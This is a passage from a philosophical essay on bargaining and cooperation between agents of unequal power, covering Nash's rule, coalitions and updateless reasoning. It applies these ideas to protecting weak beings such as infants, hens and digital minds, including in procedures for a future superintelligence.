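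Treutlein also finds that agents who reason similarly still need a bargain. To avoid waste, they all have to maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, so they need some way to set the weights. He argues against scaling everyone's utilities to a common size, because this can leave some agents worse off than if they hadn't cooperated. He suggests that Nash's rule might stand out to everyone as the solution. The disagreement point would then matter again, and he leaves open how to choose it. He thinks coercion shouldn't matter when nobody can deliver a threat, but he doesn't rule out that threats could affect what agents expect of one another.

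Coalitions are another danger. Nash's rule sometimes proposes a deal that some of the agents can improve on by cooperating only with each other. Two agents who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. A civilization with little to offer could easily be that third agent.

A more basic difficulty is that a being that knew it was stronger than everyone else would have little to gain from cooperating, while a very weak one would gladly cooperate to avoid being crushed. The strong may still have reason to support norms that protect the weak, because perhaps no being can be sure that nothing stronger exists, and others might punish a bully even if doing so harmed them. But there is no reason to expect these considerations to cancel the advantages of power exactly. One participant in an online discussion of these norms concluded that the norms of more powerful beings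 should get more weight, though somewhat less than in proportion to their power.

Hens and infants could still benefit if distant agents care about them. If many civilizations want animals everywhere to be happy, someone on Earth who cooperates with them has a reason to treat hens well as a favour to them. The hens would again depend on someone else's concern, and nobody can confirm that these civilizations exist.

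### Choosing before you know which you are

An agent could protect the weak more reliably if it followed the policy it would have chosen before learning how strong it was. Suppose a coin toss will make you either strong or weak, and the strong person can give up 1 unit to give the weak person 3. Before the toss, you would want a policy of helping, because you would gain 3 units half the time and lose 1 the other half, for an average gain of 1. Once you learn that you are strong, you would lose 1 unit by helping and gain nothing. Some decision theorists think a rational agent should help anyway, because it should follow the policy that was best before the toss. This is called updateless reasoning.

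The policy is worth adopting if an agent's chance of being weak is more than a quarter, the same threshold as in the two-type example. In that example, agents of the other type had to produce the 3 units themselves, whereas here the units come from whoever turns out to be strong. A weak agent therefore gets the help without having to do anything, even if it can never reciprocate. The reasoning is similar to Rawls's veil of ignorance, but it appeals to what the agent would have wanted for itself and doesn't require it to value fairness.

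Many people will find this hard to accept. Someone who already knows she is strong can say that the outcome is settled and that a promise she never made doesn't bind her. She can also deny that she might have been the being who needs help. But everyone who makes such choices was once an infant, and anyone could have been born into an uncontacted tribe or with a severe disability, at least in the loose sense people usually mean. It is much less clear that anyone could have been a hen, so a hen's protection would depend on the same disputed question as Rowlands's veil.

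People choosing a procedure for a future superintelligence don't know how much power they will have later. Programmers, landowners and governments that are powerful now may have nothing to bargain with once machines can do their work or defeat their armies, so they have a selfish reason to want good terms for the weak. People who hope to have their minds copied onto a computer have a similar reason to want protection for digital minds. These selfish reasons don't extend to animals such as hens, because none of these people expect to become one.
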